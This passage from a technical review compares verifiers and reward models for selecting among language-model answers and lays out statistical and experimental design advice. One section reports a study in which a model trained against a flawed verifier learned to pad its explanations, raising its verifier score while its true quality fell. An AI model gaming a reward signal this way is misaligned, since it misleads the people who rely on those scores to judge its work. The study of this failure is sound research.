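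| Policy model | Majority voting | Outcome, discriminative | Process, discriminative | Outcome, generative | Process, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

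The generative outcome model wins with every policy model, beating the next best by 2.0 to 5.0 points. The order of the other three changes with the policy model. Lee and colleagues call the generative process model uncompetitive, and it comes last with three policy models, but it comes second with Gemma and the large Llama. With pools of two instead of 16, it comes last every time. Assuming, as a guess, that two selectors differ in correctness on 15% of the questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.9 points. In that case, most of the differences among the lower three could be due to chance, but the generative outcome model's leads probably aren't.

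These results contradict two beliefs drawn from research on math problems, that process reward models beat outcome reward models and that generative verifiers beat discriminative ones. Lee and colleagues reproduced both findings on math, where the discriminative outcome model lost to majority voting with their smallest base model. Across the 14 domains, however, the two discriminative models are within a point of each other, and writing critiques clearly helps only the outcome model.

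The generative outcome model also came first overall in repeats of the MMLU-Pro test with two other 8-billion-parameter base models, one of them from the Llama family. So its lead has held when the reward model's base family changed as well as when the policy model changed.

The comparison between mathematics and the other domains is less controlled than the comparisons within each setting. The math reward models were smaller and were trained on human step labels, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labeled the steps for MMLU-Pro. Differences in subject, labels or base models could therefore explain the reversal.

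### How step errors accumulate

Lee and colleagues' main explanation is that step scores become unreliable in long answers because errors compound from step to step, as they do in tree search. If a process reward model wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and one rejected step is enough to reject the whole solution, a correct solution is accepted 90% of the time if it has five steps but only 55% of the time if it has 30.

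Their proof uses a reward model that multiplies its step probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the errors in the logarithms add up. For a solution with T steps, the expected squared error of the log score is at least

(σ² − 2kρ) · T,

where σ² is the average variance of a step's error. The term 2kρ allows errors up to k steps apart to cancel partly, with ρ limiting how strongly they do. With independent errors of σ = 0.1, a four-step solution's score is typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and a 100-step solution's by a factor of about 2.7. The experiments used the lowest step score instead of the product, but the two gave similar accuracies.

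For outcome reward models, Lee and colleagues prove that the error has an upper limit that doesn't depend on solution length. However, they assume that its variance has such a limit, so the proof can't show that outcome models cope better with long solutions. The evidence for that has to come from the experiments, where the process models did get worse at judging final answers, relative to the outcome models, as solutions got longer. The evidence across domains is weaker. The generative process model's gain over majority voting was smaller in domains with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61), but for the discriminative process model the correlation was only −0.06. With 14 domains, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 in size to be statistically significant, so only the first result clearly fits the theory.

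Process models also have trouble with solutions that recover from a mistake, because most of them learn to treat everything after a wrong step as wrong. In ProcessBench, a set of math solutions with human step labels, 15.3% contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. The outcome models judged these much more accurately than the process models did. Leniency could explain the difference, since a verifier that accepted every solution would score perfectly on this test. But when Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the outcome models' scores dropped sharply, which suggests they were not simply accepting any solution with a familiar answer.

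Filtering the training data may have hurt the generative process model further. Its critiques had to match the label of every step up to the first mistake, which is harder for long solutions. The filter kept only 28% of the training solutions, compared with 51% for the generative outcome model, and those it kept were shorter than the test solutions. Lee and colleagues tried a looser filter, which kept 45.5% of solutions and reduced the mismatch in length by about a third. Accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B rose by only 0.6 points, so the filter doesn't seem to explain much of the deficit. Relabeling the steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash raised the discriminative process model's accuracy by 1.0 point, which suggests that noisy labels had hurt it somewhat.

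### What the shared protocol leaves uncontrolled

The cleanest comparison is between the two discriminative models, which share a base model, solutions, training settings and compute, and differ only in their labels and in how they turn a solution into a score. The generative models were also trained on critiques by QwQ-32B, so part of their advantage may be knowledge from that larger model. When Lee and colleagues trained on one domain at a time, the discriminative models lost much more accuracy than the generative ones, so a study with little training data would favor the generative models more.

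Compute is the largest remaining difference. The discriminative models took 0.0005 seconds per solution and the generative outcome model took 0.057, over 100 times as long. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) counts N(1 + M) long generations for N candidates with M critiques each, and notes that the compute used for critiques could generate more candidates instead.

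Lee and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison at equal compute. Two candidates with ten critiques each take 22 generations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the generative outcome model reaches 58.1% with two candidates, while the discriminative one reaches 64.9% with 16. By this count, the discriminative model wins with all five policy models at small budgets.

The count is wrong for the largest policy model because it weights a critique the same as a solution. A 14B verifier needs about a fifth as much compute per token as a 70B policy model. If critiques and solutions are equally long, ten critiques take as much compute as two solutions, so four candidates with ten critiques each take as much as 12 candidates alone. The generative model reaches 73.9% with four candidates, ahead of the discriminative model's 72.2% with 16. So the better kind of verifier at equal compute can depend on the size of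 the policy model.

### A prompted language model with finer scores

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) prompt a general language model, without training it as a verifier, to compare the work of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. The verifier reads the records of two runs and rates each on a 20-point scale.

An ordinary judge returns only the most probable rating. LLM-as-a-Verifier averages all 20 ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Suppose the model gives one run a 60% chance of a 15 and a 40% chance of a 12, and another run a 60% chance of a 15 and a 40% chance of an 18. An ordinary judge rates both 15, but the weighted averages are 13.8 and 16.2. The method repeats this K times for each of C criteria, so a run's score is

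R = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(g) φ(g),

where p(g) is the probability of rating g under that criterion and repetition, and φ(g) is its numerical value. The standard setup uses eight repetitions and three criteria: whether the run meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors. Because comparing every pair of runs is expensive, a short first round picks the leading runs, and the others are compared only with those.

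Kwok and colleagues measured the verifier's accuracy as how often it scores a successful run above a failed one for the same task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, finer-grained scores raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%, and using 16 repetitions instead of one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.4% with a single criterion and 78.3% with all three combined.

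The gain from finer scores depends on how ties count. This measure treats a tie as a failure, but someone who must choose between two tied runs can pick at random and be right half the time. Kwok and colleagues report tie rates for GPT-5.5, which doesn't reveal its token probabilities. They compared its whole-number ratings with a version in which Gemini 2.5 Flash reads GPT-5.5's reasoning and supplies the fine-grained scores:

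| Repetitions | GPT-5.5 ratings | Ties | GPT-5.5 ratings, half credit for ties | Fine-grained scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 10.9 | 80.4 | 80.1 |
| 4 | 77.6 | 7.0 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| 16 | 79.1 | 5.0 | 81.6 | 81.2 |

The advantage disappears when ties get half credit. Finer scores can still help in particular cases. For two runs of a database task, a five-point judge scored the correct run higher 12 times in 100 and tied 88 times, so breaking ties at random would give an expected 56 correct picks. The 20-point weighted average was higher for the correct run 77 times.

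### Where the advantage was tested

The selection results compare the chosen run with an average single run:

| Benchmark | Policy models | One run | Selected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.5, five runs | 83.1 | 86.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, one run each | 76.1 | 78.2 |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | Claude Opus 4.8, five runs | 70.2 | 73.3 |

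On Terminal-Bench, the gain is three tasks, whereas a perfect selector would add eight. On SWE-Bench Verified, always submitting Opus 4.5's run would score 76.8%, so selection adds 1.4 points over the best single model. Kwok and colleagues also compared their tournament with V1, an earlier method that compares candidates in pairs. With 20 runs per Terminal-Bench task, their best budget-limited version reached 67.1% and V1's best reached 65.9%, a difference of about one task.

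Gemini 2.5 Flash was the verifier on both coding benchmarks. Kwok and colleagues kept it when they tested two more combinations of policy model and agent software on Terminal-Bench. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the policy model, selection raised accuracy from 74.7% to 79.4%. The other test used GPT-5.3-Codex and compared the selected runs with single runs from different models, so its gain combines the effects of selection and the choice of policy model. Earlier results on a project page by Kwok, Li and colleagues also use Gemini 2.5 Flash.

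For robotics, they switched to Qwen 3.6 35B and used it to judge which of two videos shows a robot making more progress. It was right 87.4% of the time with fine-grained scores and eight repetitions, compared with 70.8% as an ordinary judge. This shows that the scoring method can work with another model, but the task changed along with the verifier and involved no selection from a pool. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether the selection gains on coding tasks survive a different verifier.

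### How close the top scores are

Sun and colleagues rescored runs that Kwok and colleagues had released, with five runs for each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. In 36 of these pools, some runs pass and others fail, so selection matters. They scored the 180 runs in these pools with LLM-as-a-Verifier, using GPT-5.6-luna as the underlying model. If s₁ is the highest score in a pool and s₂ the second highest, the gap is

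g = s₁ − s₂.

The median gap was 0.049, and 14 of the 36 gaps were below 0.02. All 180 scores were between 0.346 and 0.625.

When the gap between the top two runs is small, another scoring model can reverse their order by shifting their scores slightly. Suppose the new model changes each score by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.03, an invented figure. The top two runs then switch places 32% of the time at a gap of 0.02, 12% at a gap of 0.049, and less than 1% at a gap of 0.1. The other three runs can also overtake the leader. But a switch only matters if one run passes and the other fails, and the gap doesn't distinguish such pairs from two passing runs.

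The scores also look closer together than the underlying ratings are. LLM-as-a-Verifier rescales ratings to between 0 and 1 and uses the logistic function to turn the difference between two runs into a win probability. The largest possible difference, 1, gives a probability of 0.73, so every score lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If Sun and colleagues' scores are averages of these probabilities, as their setup suggests, a gap of 0.049 corresponds to roughly three or four points on the 20-point scale, and 0.02 to one or two points. Sun and colleagues don't report how much the scores for the 180 runs change when the scoring is repeated or the model is replaced, so we can't compare that variation with the gaps to judge how fragile the choices are.

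### Checking the work instead of reading about it

Their own verifier, Agent-as-a-Verifier, replaces the score with a set of checks. It works like this:

1. It replays a run's commands to rebuild the files the agent left behind.
2. One language-model role lists the claims the run depends on. Another derives the task's requirements without seeing the run, so the agent's own account can't lower the standard.
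3. Other roles look for gaps in the requirements, propose checks, run them and review the evidence.
4. An ordinary program combines the results into one of five verdicts, from "verified" down to "refuted", and selection takes the run with the best verdict.

These are the numbers of tasks for which each method received credit:

| Verifier | Underlying model | All 89 tasks | 36 mixed pools |
|---|---|---|---|
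| LLM-as-a-Verifier, written ratings | GPT-5.6-luna | 74 | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, token probabilities | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | GPT-5.6-luna | 80 | 30 |

Sun and colleagues emphasize the six-task lead over LLM-as-a-Verifier when both methods use GPT-5.6-luna, a comparison they say isolates the effect of the verification method. But GPT-5.6-luna doesn't provide token probabilities, so LLM-as-a-Verifier had to run without its fine-grained scores. The lead is about two tasks over the version with those scores, which uses a different underlying model.

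The credit rule also favors Agent-as-a-Verifier. A task counts as solved if any of the top-ranked runs passes, so a verifier that gave all five runs the same verdict would get credit for every mixed pool. Ties are more likely with five verdicts than with continuous scores, although a secondary ranking rule breaks some of them. Giving each tied group credit for its share of passing runs would be fairer.

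The methods also differ in what they can inspect and how long they take. Agent-as-a-Verifier inspects the final files, while LLM-as-a-Verifier reads only the record of the run. Agent-as-a-Verifier takes tens of minutes to check one run, compared with about three minutes to generate it and seconds for each comparison by LLM-as-a-Verifier. Dozens of new runs could be generated in the time Agent-as-a-Verifier takes to check five.

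The benchmark's tests can also penalize a verifier that is right. One task asked for a fast program to compute eigenvectors of small matrices. One run's program passed the tests, but Agent-as-a-Verifier rejected it after finding a two-by-two matrix for which the program's answer violated the condition stated in the task. The benchmark counts this correct rejection as a mistake.

Sun and colleagues also changed the model in Agent-as-a-Verifier from GPT-5.6-luna to GPT-5.6-terra, keeping the procedure fixed. On a document-retrieval task, luna had verified a failing run because it relied on the agent's own ranking of the documents. It had also refuted a passing run because no output showed the required software version. Terra corrected both errors, which changed the selected run from a failing one to a passing one. Both models made the same mistakes on two other tasks. On one of those tasks,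 they rejected a passing program because it imported a standard Python module that the task hadn't listed.

Explicit checks don't make selection independent of the underlying model. Sun and colleagues chose these pools because luna had made errors there, which gave terra many chances to improve on luna's results and few to do worse. Measuring how much the choice of model matters would require running terra on all 36 pools, including the 30 for which luna received credit.

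## How to design the test: baselines, model families, choice of reward models and statistics

There are decent reasons to test a new selection method with only one reward model. The method and the baseline share it, so neither has a better scorer. A company that deploys selection often has just one reward model and wants to know what works with it. Testing every combination also takes a lot of work, since three policy models, five reward models and four tasks already make 60 comparisons, and some methods need retraining for each.

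These arguments support a claim about that reward model, but not a claim that the method is better in general. Sharing a reward model cancels only what affects both methods equally, and the reversals between tree search and best-of-N happened even though both methods shared one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-N. It always picks the best candidate, so no other rule that chooses from the same pool can do better. Any lead over best-of-N on a shared pool therefore depends on the reward model's mistakes, and a study with one reward model measures how well the method performs given that model's mistakes. Tree search can still win with a perfect reward model because it changes the pool. Companies also replace their reward models, and a result for the old one may not carry over.

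Limited compute is a weak reason to test only one reward model when a method chooses among finished answers, because the policy model has to write the pool only once. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a reward-model benchmark of nearly 1,900 prompts, most with four answers, which takes about 8 minutes to run for a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters. A pool of 16 answers to each of 500 problems has about as many answers, so scoring it with another reward model should also take minutes if the answers are of similar length. Limited compute is a stronger reason for tree search, because each new reward model requires new generation.

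### What each baseline can reveal

Each baseline tests a different way in which a reported gain could be misleading:

| Baseline | What a strong result for it would mean |
|---|---|
| One greedy answer | The method may only be repairing the harm from random sampling |
| Random pick from the pool | The reward model adds little or does harm |
| Majority voting | Agreement among candidates works as well without a reward model |
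| Weighted voting | A lead over best-of-N may come from counting agreement |
| Best-of-N with a tuned N | The original lead came from a badly chosen pool size |
| Shortest answer, or the policy model's own confidence | A simple shortcut explains the gain |
| Oracle ceiling close to the baseline | The pool leaves little room for any selector |

A single answer is a different baseline from a random pick among samples if it comes from greedy decoding, though researchers often treat the two as the same. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026), a language model with 1 billion parameters, before any further training, solved 42.3% of GSM8K validation problems with greedy decoding and 21.4% when sampling at a temperature of 1. A selection method could double the accuracy of a random pick from such samples and still only roughly match greedy decoding.

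Cheap rules can be surprisingly strong. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a second model to reconstruct the policy model's reasoning from its answer. As a verifier, this model prefers candidates whose reasoning is probable given their answer. Korman compared it with several cheap rules on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression that turns four given numbers into a target number. These are the percentages of correct selections from shared pools of 32, counting only prompts whose pool contained both correct and incorrect answers:

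| Selection by | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 56.1 | 63.8 |
| Majority voting | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9 | 69.9 |
| Policy model's own confidence | 75.7 | 63.1 |
| Korman's verifier | 96.9 | 76.5 |

Choosing the shortest reasoning beats majority voting by 11.6 points on Countdown and loses to it by 5.5 points on GSM8K. A study that used majority voting as its only baseline would therefore overstate how much the verifier adds on Countdown. The comparison also lacks the most obvious baseline for Countdown, a short program that evaluates the expression and checks the result without error.

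In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) compared a trained verifier with a wider set of selection rules that take little compute. The verifier has about 2 million parameters and reads the policy model's internal activations. Across four sizes of Qwen3 and four sets of math problems, it beat the best rule in 12 of 16 settings, tied in two and lost in two, with a median lead of half a point. The comparison favors the rules, because Li and Zhu picked the best one for each setting after seeing the results. The best rule sometimes chose the shortest answer, sometimes the most probable one, and sometimes the one with the lowest or steadiest uncertainty. It would be fairer to pick the rule on separate tuning problems, as one would pick the method's own settings.

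For open-ended answers, minimum Bayes risk decoding can replace majority voting. It needs no reward model if it uses a general measure of text similarity instead of a translation metric.

### One pool and one budget

All rules that select from finished answers should choose from the same pool. Otherwise, one method may win because it happened to get better candidates. Methods that guide generation must produce their own candidates, so a fair comparison gives each method the same budget and runs it several times.

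That budget has to include the verifier. Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, point out that most such studies of image generation count only calls to the generator. They used a generator that makes an image in a single step, so verification takes up much of the total time. Generating and checking two images took 554 milliseconds with a standard vision-language verifier. Four images took 565 milliseconds with their own verifier, which reads the generator's internal activations. Comparing the two systems at N = 4 would hide the fact that the one with the standard verifier takes about twice as long (1,108 milliseconds).

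The difference can be far larger when a method uses many verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2026) presents Weaver, which combines the scores of up to 33 reward models and language-model judges. Scoring 100 answers to one question with all of them took roughly 35 times as much compute as generating the answers. Majority voting would gain little from the same compute, since its measured accuracy levels off after a small number of answers, but a study can't assume this for a new task.

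### Crossing policy models with reward models

If a study changes the policy model and the reward model together, nobody can tell which change mattered. A crossed design tests every policy model with every reward model. It can also show whether the advantage depends on the combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method mainly corrects mistakes that reward models make on unfamiliar writing, and that these are its leads over best-of-N:

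| | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama policy model | +1 | +4 |
| Qwen policy model | +4 | +1 |

Testing only the Llama policy model would suggest that the method works better with Qwen-based reward models, and testing only the Qwen policy model would suggest the opposite. The full table shows that the method helps most when the policy model and reward model come from different lineages. Adaptive sample allocation had a real problem of this type, as it lost its gain only when one particular reward model scored Qwen answers.

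Malik and colleagues found some evidence that lineage matters in this way. They had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, and each group of reward models ranked the output of its own base family higher than other groups did. This preference matters more when the candidates come from several policy models, because it can't favor one candidate over another by source if they all come from the same model.

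A reward model can select well without sharing the policy model's lineage. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models both to train a policy model based on Tulu, a version of Llama with different later training, and to select from 16 of its answers. Training with the three reward models built on Llama's own instruction-tuned model gave average scores of 54.5 to 56.4, compared with about 60 for most of those built on Tulu. But the same three models were the best at selecting from 16 answers. Advice about choosing a reward model for training therefore may not apply to selection.

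The policy models also need to produce a mix of correct and incorrect answers for the selectors to choose between. Malik and colleagues wanted to include stronger policy models in their best-of-16 test, but found that too many of the sampled answers were correct for the results to distinguish the reward models. Counting the prompts with both correct and incorrect candidates would reveal this problem before the policy model is chosen.

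A method that reads the policy model's internals has to be retrained for each new policy model. Li and Zhu did this for three Llama models and two sets of problems. Their verifier beat a text-based one in all six cases, by 3.1 to 8.1 points, which is good evidence that this advantage isn't specific to Qwen. However, these results don't show whether the method still wins under a different reward model, because the verifier is itself the method.

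### Choosing reward models from weak to strong

The reward models in a test should vary in quality as well as lineage, because many methods help most when the reward model is poor. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show how much this matters. They generated 128 answers per prompt with a Mistral policy model, selected among them with five reward models, and graded the selected answers with a sixth, Eurus-RM-7B, as the reference. Their regularized version of best-of-N subtracts a penalty from each answer's score in proportion to how much the answer differs from the rest of the pool.

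These are the results on prompts designed to test harmlessness. Agreement is the rank correlation between the selecting reward model and the reference. The last three columns give win rates against ordinary best-of-N, so 50 means a tie.

| Reward model | Agreement | Random pick | Minimum Bayes risk | Regularized best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 62.2 |
| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3 | 50.7 | 57.1 |
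| PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 |
| OASST | 0.37 | 26.7 | 40.8 | 52.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1 | 14.8 | 49.9 |

The regularized method wins clearly with the two weakest reward models and is close to a tie with the other three. Its 62.2% win rate with SHP-Large is against a best-of-N baseline that does worse than picking at random. Minimum Bayes risk decoding ignores the reward model, so it should return the same answers with every reward model. Its win rate still falls from 57.4% to 14.8% because better reward models improve best-of-N.

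The correlation alone doesn't explain why SHP-Large failed. If an agreement of 0.09 held within prompts, the Gaussian model would predict that best-of-128 beats a random answer about 57% of the time, but the actual rate was only 47%. The reward model probably makes worse mistakes at the top of its ranking than elsewhere.

These five reward models cover a good range of quality, but quality is confounded with lineage. The two weakest are different sizes of the same model. The strongest descends from Mistral-7B, as do the policy model and the reference, so some of its high agreement may come from shared errors, as happens with related translation metrics. A better set would include a weak and a strong reward model from each of several lineages.

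Researchers can also train their own set of reward models of varying quality. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) trained three reward models from the same base on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 preference examples. Their average rank correlations with a larger reference model were 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36. This approach varies quality while keeping the base model fixed, although the last doubling of the data raised the correlation by only 0.03.

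A benchmark can help with a first sorting of existing reward models. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the average RewardBench 2 score and average best-of-16 results on seven tasks. This correlation is strong, but it comes from a single, fairly weak policy model and depends on the wide range of quality among the reward models. For the 17 reward models they used for both training and selection, the published scores give a correlation of 0.92, which drops to 0.66 without three deliberately bad models. One reward model with a benchmark score of 60.0 led to a better best-of-16 result (53.6) than another with a score of 68.7 (52.4). The benchmark can therefore separate weak, medium and strong reward models, but it can't reliably order those that are close.

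Taking the top few reward models from a ranking is a bad way to get variety. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 list of leading models, all 17 dedicated reward models descend from Llama 3 or Gemma 2, and the rest are prompted language models.

Different base models don't guarantee different weaknesses either. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five base models on two preference data sets, Skywork's and Tulu's. All five scored 60 to 63% at recognizing factual errors when trained on Skywork's data, and 69 to 75% when trained on Tulu's. The Skywork-trained models were better in every case at recognizing answers that miss the point of the question. The base model matters too. With both data sets combined, the average score was 64.9 for plain Llama 8B and 72.8 for its instruction-tuned version. Two reward models should therefore count as separate lineages only if both their base models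 and their training data differ.

### How much verifiers differ, and what they share

Saad-Falcon and colleagues give an idea of how much the choice can matter. Their 33 verifiers have between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and the success rates of individual verifiers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. The table shows results for 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B:

| Selection by | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
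|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 |
| Top reward model on RewardBench | 78.2 | 49.7 | 86.0 | 77.0 |
| Average of the top ten | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 |
| Oracle ceiling | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |

The highest-ranked reward model on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, loses to majority voting by 24 problems on MATH-500 and beats it on the other three sets. Its lead on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is about five questions and could easily be chance.

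Averaging the top ten reward models does worse than a single sample on two of the four sets. If ten decent verifiers made independent mistakes, the average should have helped. Saad-Falcon and colleagues mainly blame the low-quality verifiers, which count as much as the good ones in a plain average. But they also found that each additional verifier helped less even with weighting, and attribute this to biases the verifiers share on hard questions. Weaver's weighted combination reached 93.4% on MATH-500, so the verifiers do contain different information, but testing a method with 33 of them would still provide far fewer than 33 independent tests.

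### Degrading one verifier on purpose

Degrading a single verifier step by step can show how much error a method tolerates before it loses its advantage, because only the verifier's accuracy changes, whereas two real reward models differ in many ways at once. This test needs a task with a known correct answer, but it can reuse an existing pool of candidate responses and takes almost no compute.

Hou did this with a fixed pool of 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K problems. A program checked the answers, and Hou then flipped a random share of its verdicts. Majority voting, which uses no verdicts, was correct on 45.5% of the problems.

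| Verifier | Best-of-32 | Lead over majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 77.2 | +31.7 |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1 | +7.6 |
| 30% flipped | 28.7 | −16.8 |
| 50% flipped | 21.1 | −24.4 |
| Checks only the answer's format | 21.3 | −24.2 |

The advantage disappears between 10% and 30%, at about 16% if the decline is linear. Swapping one real reward model for another could show that the winner changed, but not the percentage at which it changed.

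The steep decline makes sense when correct answers are rare. Suppose the policy model is right 10% of the time. If 10% of verdicts are flipped, 9% of all candidates are correct answers marked correct, and another 9% are wrong answers marked correct. Best-of-N then has an even chance of returning a correct answer. With 30% flipped, the chance is about 21%.

Random flips would hurt some methods less than real errors would. If the same wrong answer appears ten times in a pool, a 10% flip rate would mark about one of the ten as correct, and weighted voting would largely average this out. A real reward model might overrate all ten. Hou's format check was meant to represent a verifier that measures the wrong thing, but about 94% of the policy model's answers had the required format, so selecting with the check was close to picking at random.

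Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested more realistic errors. They had language models explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. Because the program had a limited number of possible inputs, they could compute exactly which reasons mattered. They then degraded the exact verifier in seven ways and measured each version's *selection error*, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations.

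Arunkumar and colleagues found that verifiers with similar selection errors had different effects on training. Random noise in 15% of the recorded reasons gave a selection error of 14.3%, and only weakened the learning signal. A verifier that rewarded relevant reasons but didn't penalize irrelevant ones had an error of 13.2%, and the model trained with it learned to pad its explanations. The model's score from that verifier reached 0.974, while its true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.692. The study didn't use these verifiers for best-of-N, so it doesn't show which selection methods are more robust to these errors. But error rate alone doesn't describe a verifier well, so a degradation test should include at least one systematic error, such as a bonus for length, alongside random noise.

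### Uncertainty from the prompts

Both methods answer the same prompts, so the analysis should compare them prompt by prompt. Paired resampling, also called a paired bootstrap, works like this:

1. For each prompt and each reward model, subtract the baseline's result from the method's result.
2. Draw a new set of prompts of the same size at random, with replacement, and keep all results for a prompt together.
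3. Recalculate the advantage D(r) for each reward model and the difference between the advantages.
4. Repeat this about 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

If the study drew several pools per prompt, it should average over them in the first step. Repeated pools reduce the noise from sampling answers, but they don't add new prompts.

Pairing results by problem can halve the standard error of the difference between two methods. Suppose each method solves about 70% of 500 problems, and on 10% of the problems only one method is correct. The standard error of the difference is 2.9 points if the results are treated as independent and 1.4 if they are paired. With pairing, a 3-point lead is about two standard errors instead of one.

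Showing that the advantage changed between reward models takes more data. If the paired differences under the two reward models are unrelated, the standard error of D(r₁) − D(r₂) in this example is 2 points. The test would need about 2,000 problems for a 2-point change to equal two standard errors.

Every selector scores the same on a prompt whose candidates are all correct or all wrong. Korman left these prompts out, keeping 472 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. This makes the differences between selectors easier to see but also makes them look larger. The verifier's lead of 1.1 points over majority voting would be 0.4 points across all the problems.

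The selection method also needs separate tuning for each reward model. Ichihara and colleagues found that the best penalty strength for regularized best-of-N on the harmlessness prompts ranged from 0.0001 to 20, depending on the reward model. These were the lowest and highest values they tried, so the true optimum may lie outside that range. They chose the strength on 1,000 separate prompts to avoid tuning on the test data. The pool size for best-of-N should be tuned the same way, since unequal tuning can create an advantage by itself.

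A careful study can report two results for each new reward model, one with the old settings and one after retuning. The first matters to someone who wants to replace a reward model without collecting new labels. The second shows whether the method itself still helps. If the method wins only after retuning, it is useful but needs labeled problems each time the reward model changes.

### Reward models as a sample

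Adding prompts makes the result more precise for the reward models in the study, but doesn't show whether it would hold for another one. To estimate that, the analysis has to treat the reward models as a sample from a larger population. Suppose a method leads best-of-N by 6, 4, 3, 1 and −1 points with five unrelated reward models. The average lead is 2.6 points, and the standard deviation between reward models is 2.7. With only five values, the 95% interval for the average runs from −0.8 to 6.0. The interval for the lead with one new reward model is much wider, from about −5.6 to 10.8.

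With a single reward model, no estimate of this spread is possible, however many prompts the study has.

The simplest test for a general advantage ignores the size of the leads and counts wins. This is the *sign test*. If the method were equally likely to win or lose with each new reward model, the probability of five wins in five independent swaps would be

p = (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 0.031.

The one-sided p-value for five wins out of five is 1/32, but a one-sided test is appropriate only if the researchers predicted the direction in advance. The two-sided p-value is 1/16, so reaching the usual 5% level would take six wins out of six. Four wins out of five give a one-sided p-value of 6/32, or 0.19, which is weak evidence.

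Five wins out of five is only evidence that the method wins with more than half of the reward models in the population. The 95% lower confidence limit on that share is 55%, so the method could still lose with over 40% of them. Showing that it wins with at least 90% at the same confidence level would take 29 wins out of 29.

Shared lineage weakens the test because related reward models tend to give the same result. Suppose that five reward models all have the same base and training data, and that there is an even chance that they simply all produce the same winner. Otherwise, their results are independent. Five wins then have a probability of

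½ · ½ + ½ · 1/32 ≈ 0.27,

instead of 0.03. If the five came from two lineages and the members of each always agreed, the study would have only two independent results, and p would be 1/4. The safest approach is to average the leads within each lineage first and then count lineages.

There is a similar formula for averages. If the leads under k reward models have an average correlation of c with one another, the k reward models provide as much information about the average lead as

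k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent ones. With c = 0.3, Weaver's 33 verifiers would be worth about three.

Sharing prompts across reward models also makes their results dependent. If two methods are equally good, a set of problems that happens to favor one can give it a small lead under all five reward models. Each win should therefore exceed the sampling error from prompts, or the study should use different prompts for each reward model. Li and Zhu's 12 wins and two losses against low-compute rules would give a one-sided p of 0.006 if the settings were independent. But their 16 settings combine four sizes of one model family with four sets of problems, so the evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests.

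The sign test also can't show whether an advantage stays the same size. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated their training experiment in ten runs with a verifier that rewarded padding. True quality was lower than with the exact verifier in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven, but the size of the loss varied too much for them to claim that that size replicated.

### A minimal and a full design

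The minimal design suits a low-budget study that introduces a selection method, while the full design is for claims about reward models in general.

| | Minimal design | Full design |
|---|---|---|
| Policy models | One, with many mixed pools | Three families, crossed with all reward models |
| Reward models | One weak and one strong, with different bases and training data | Six or more separate lineages, with weak and strong models in each |
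| Task | One with checkable answers | Several, including an open-ended one with human grades |
| Prompts | 500 | 2,000 |
| Baselines | All seven | All seven |
| Settings | Retuned for each reward model | Both retuned and carried over |
| Degraded verifier | Random errors | Random and systematic errors |
| Statistics | Paired intervals for each advantage and for the change | The same, plus the average, the spread and a sign test across lineages |

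In either design, the study can swap the tuning and test halves of the prompts, as Snell and colleagues did, so that every prompt is used for both tuning and testing.

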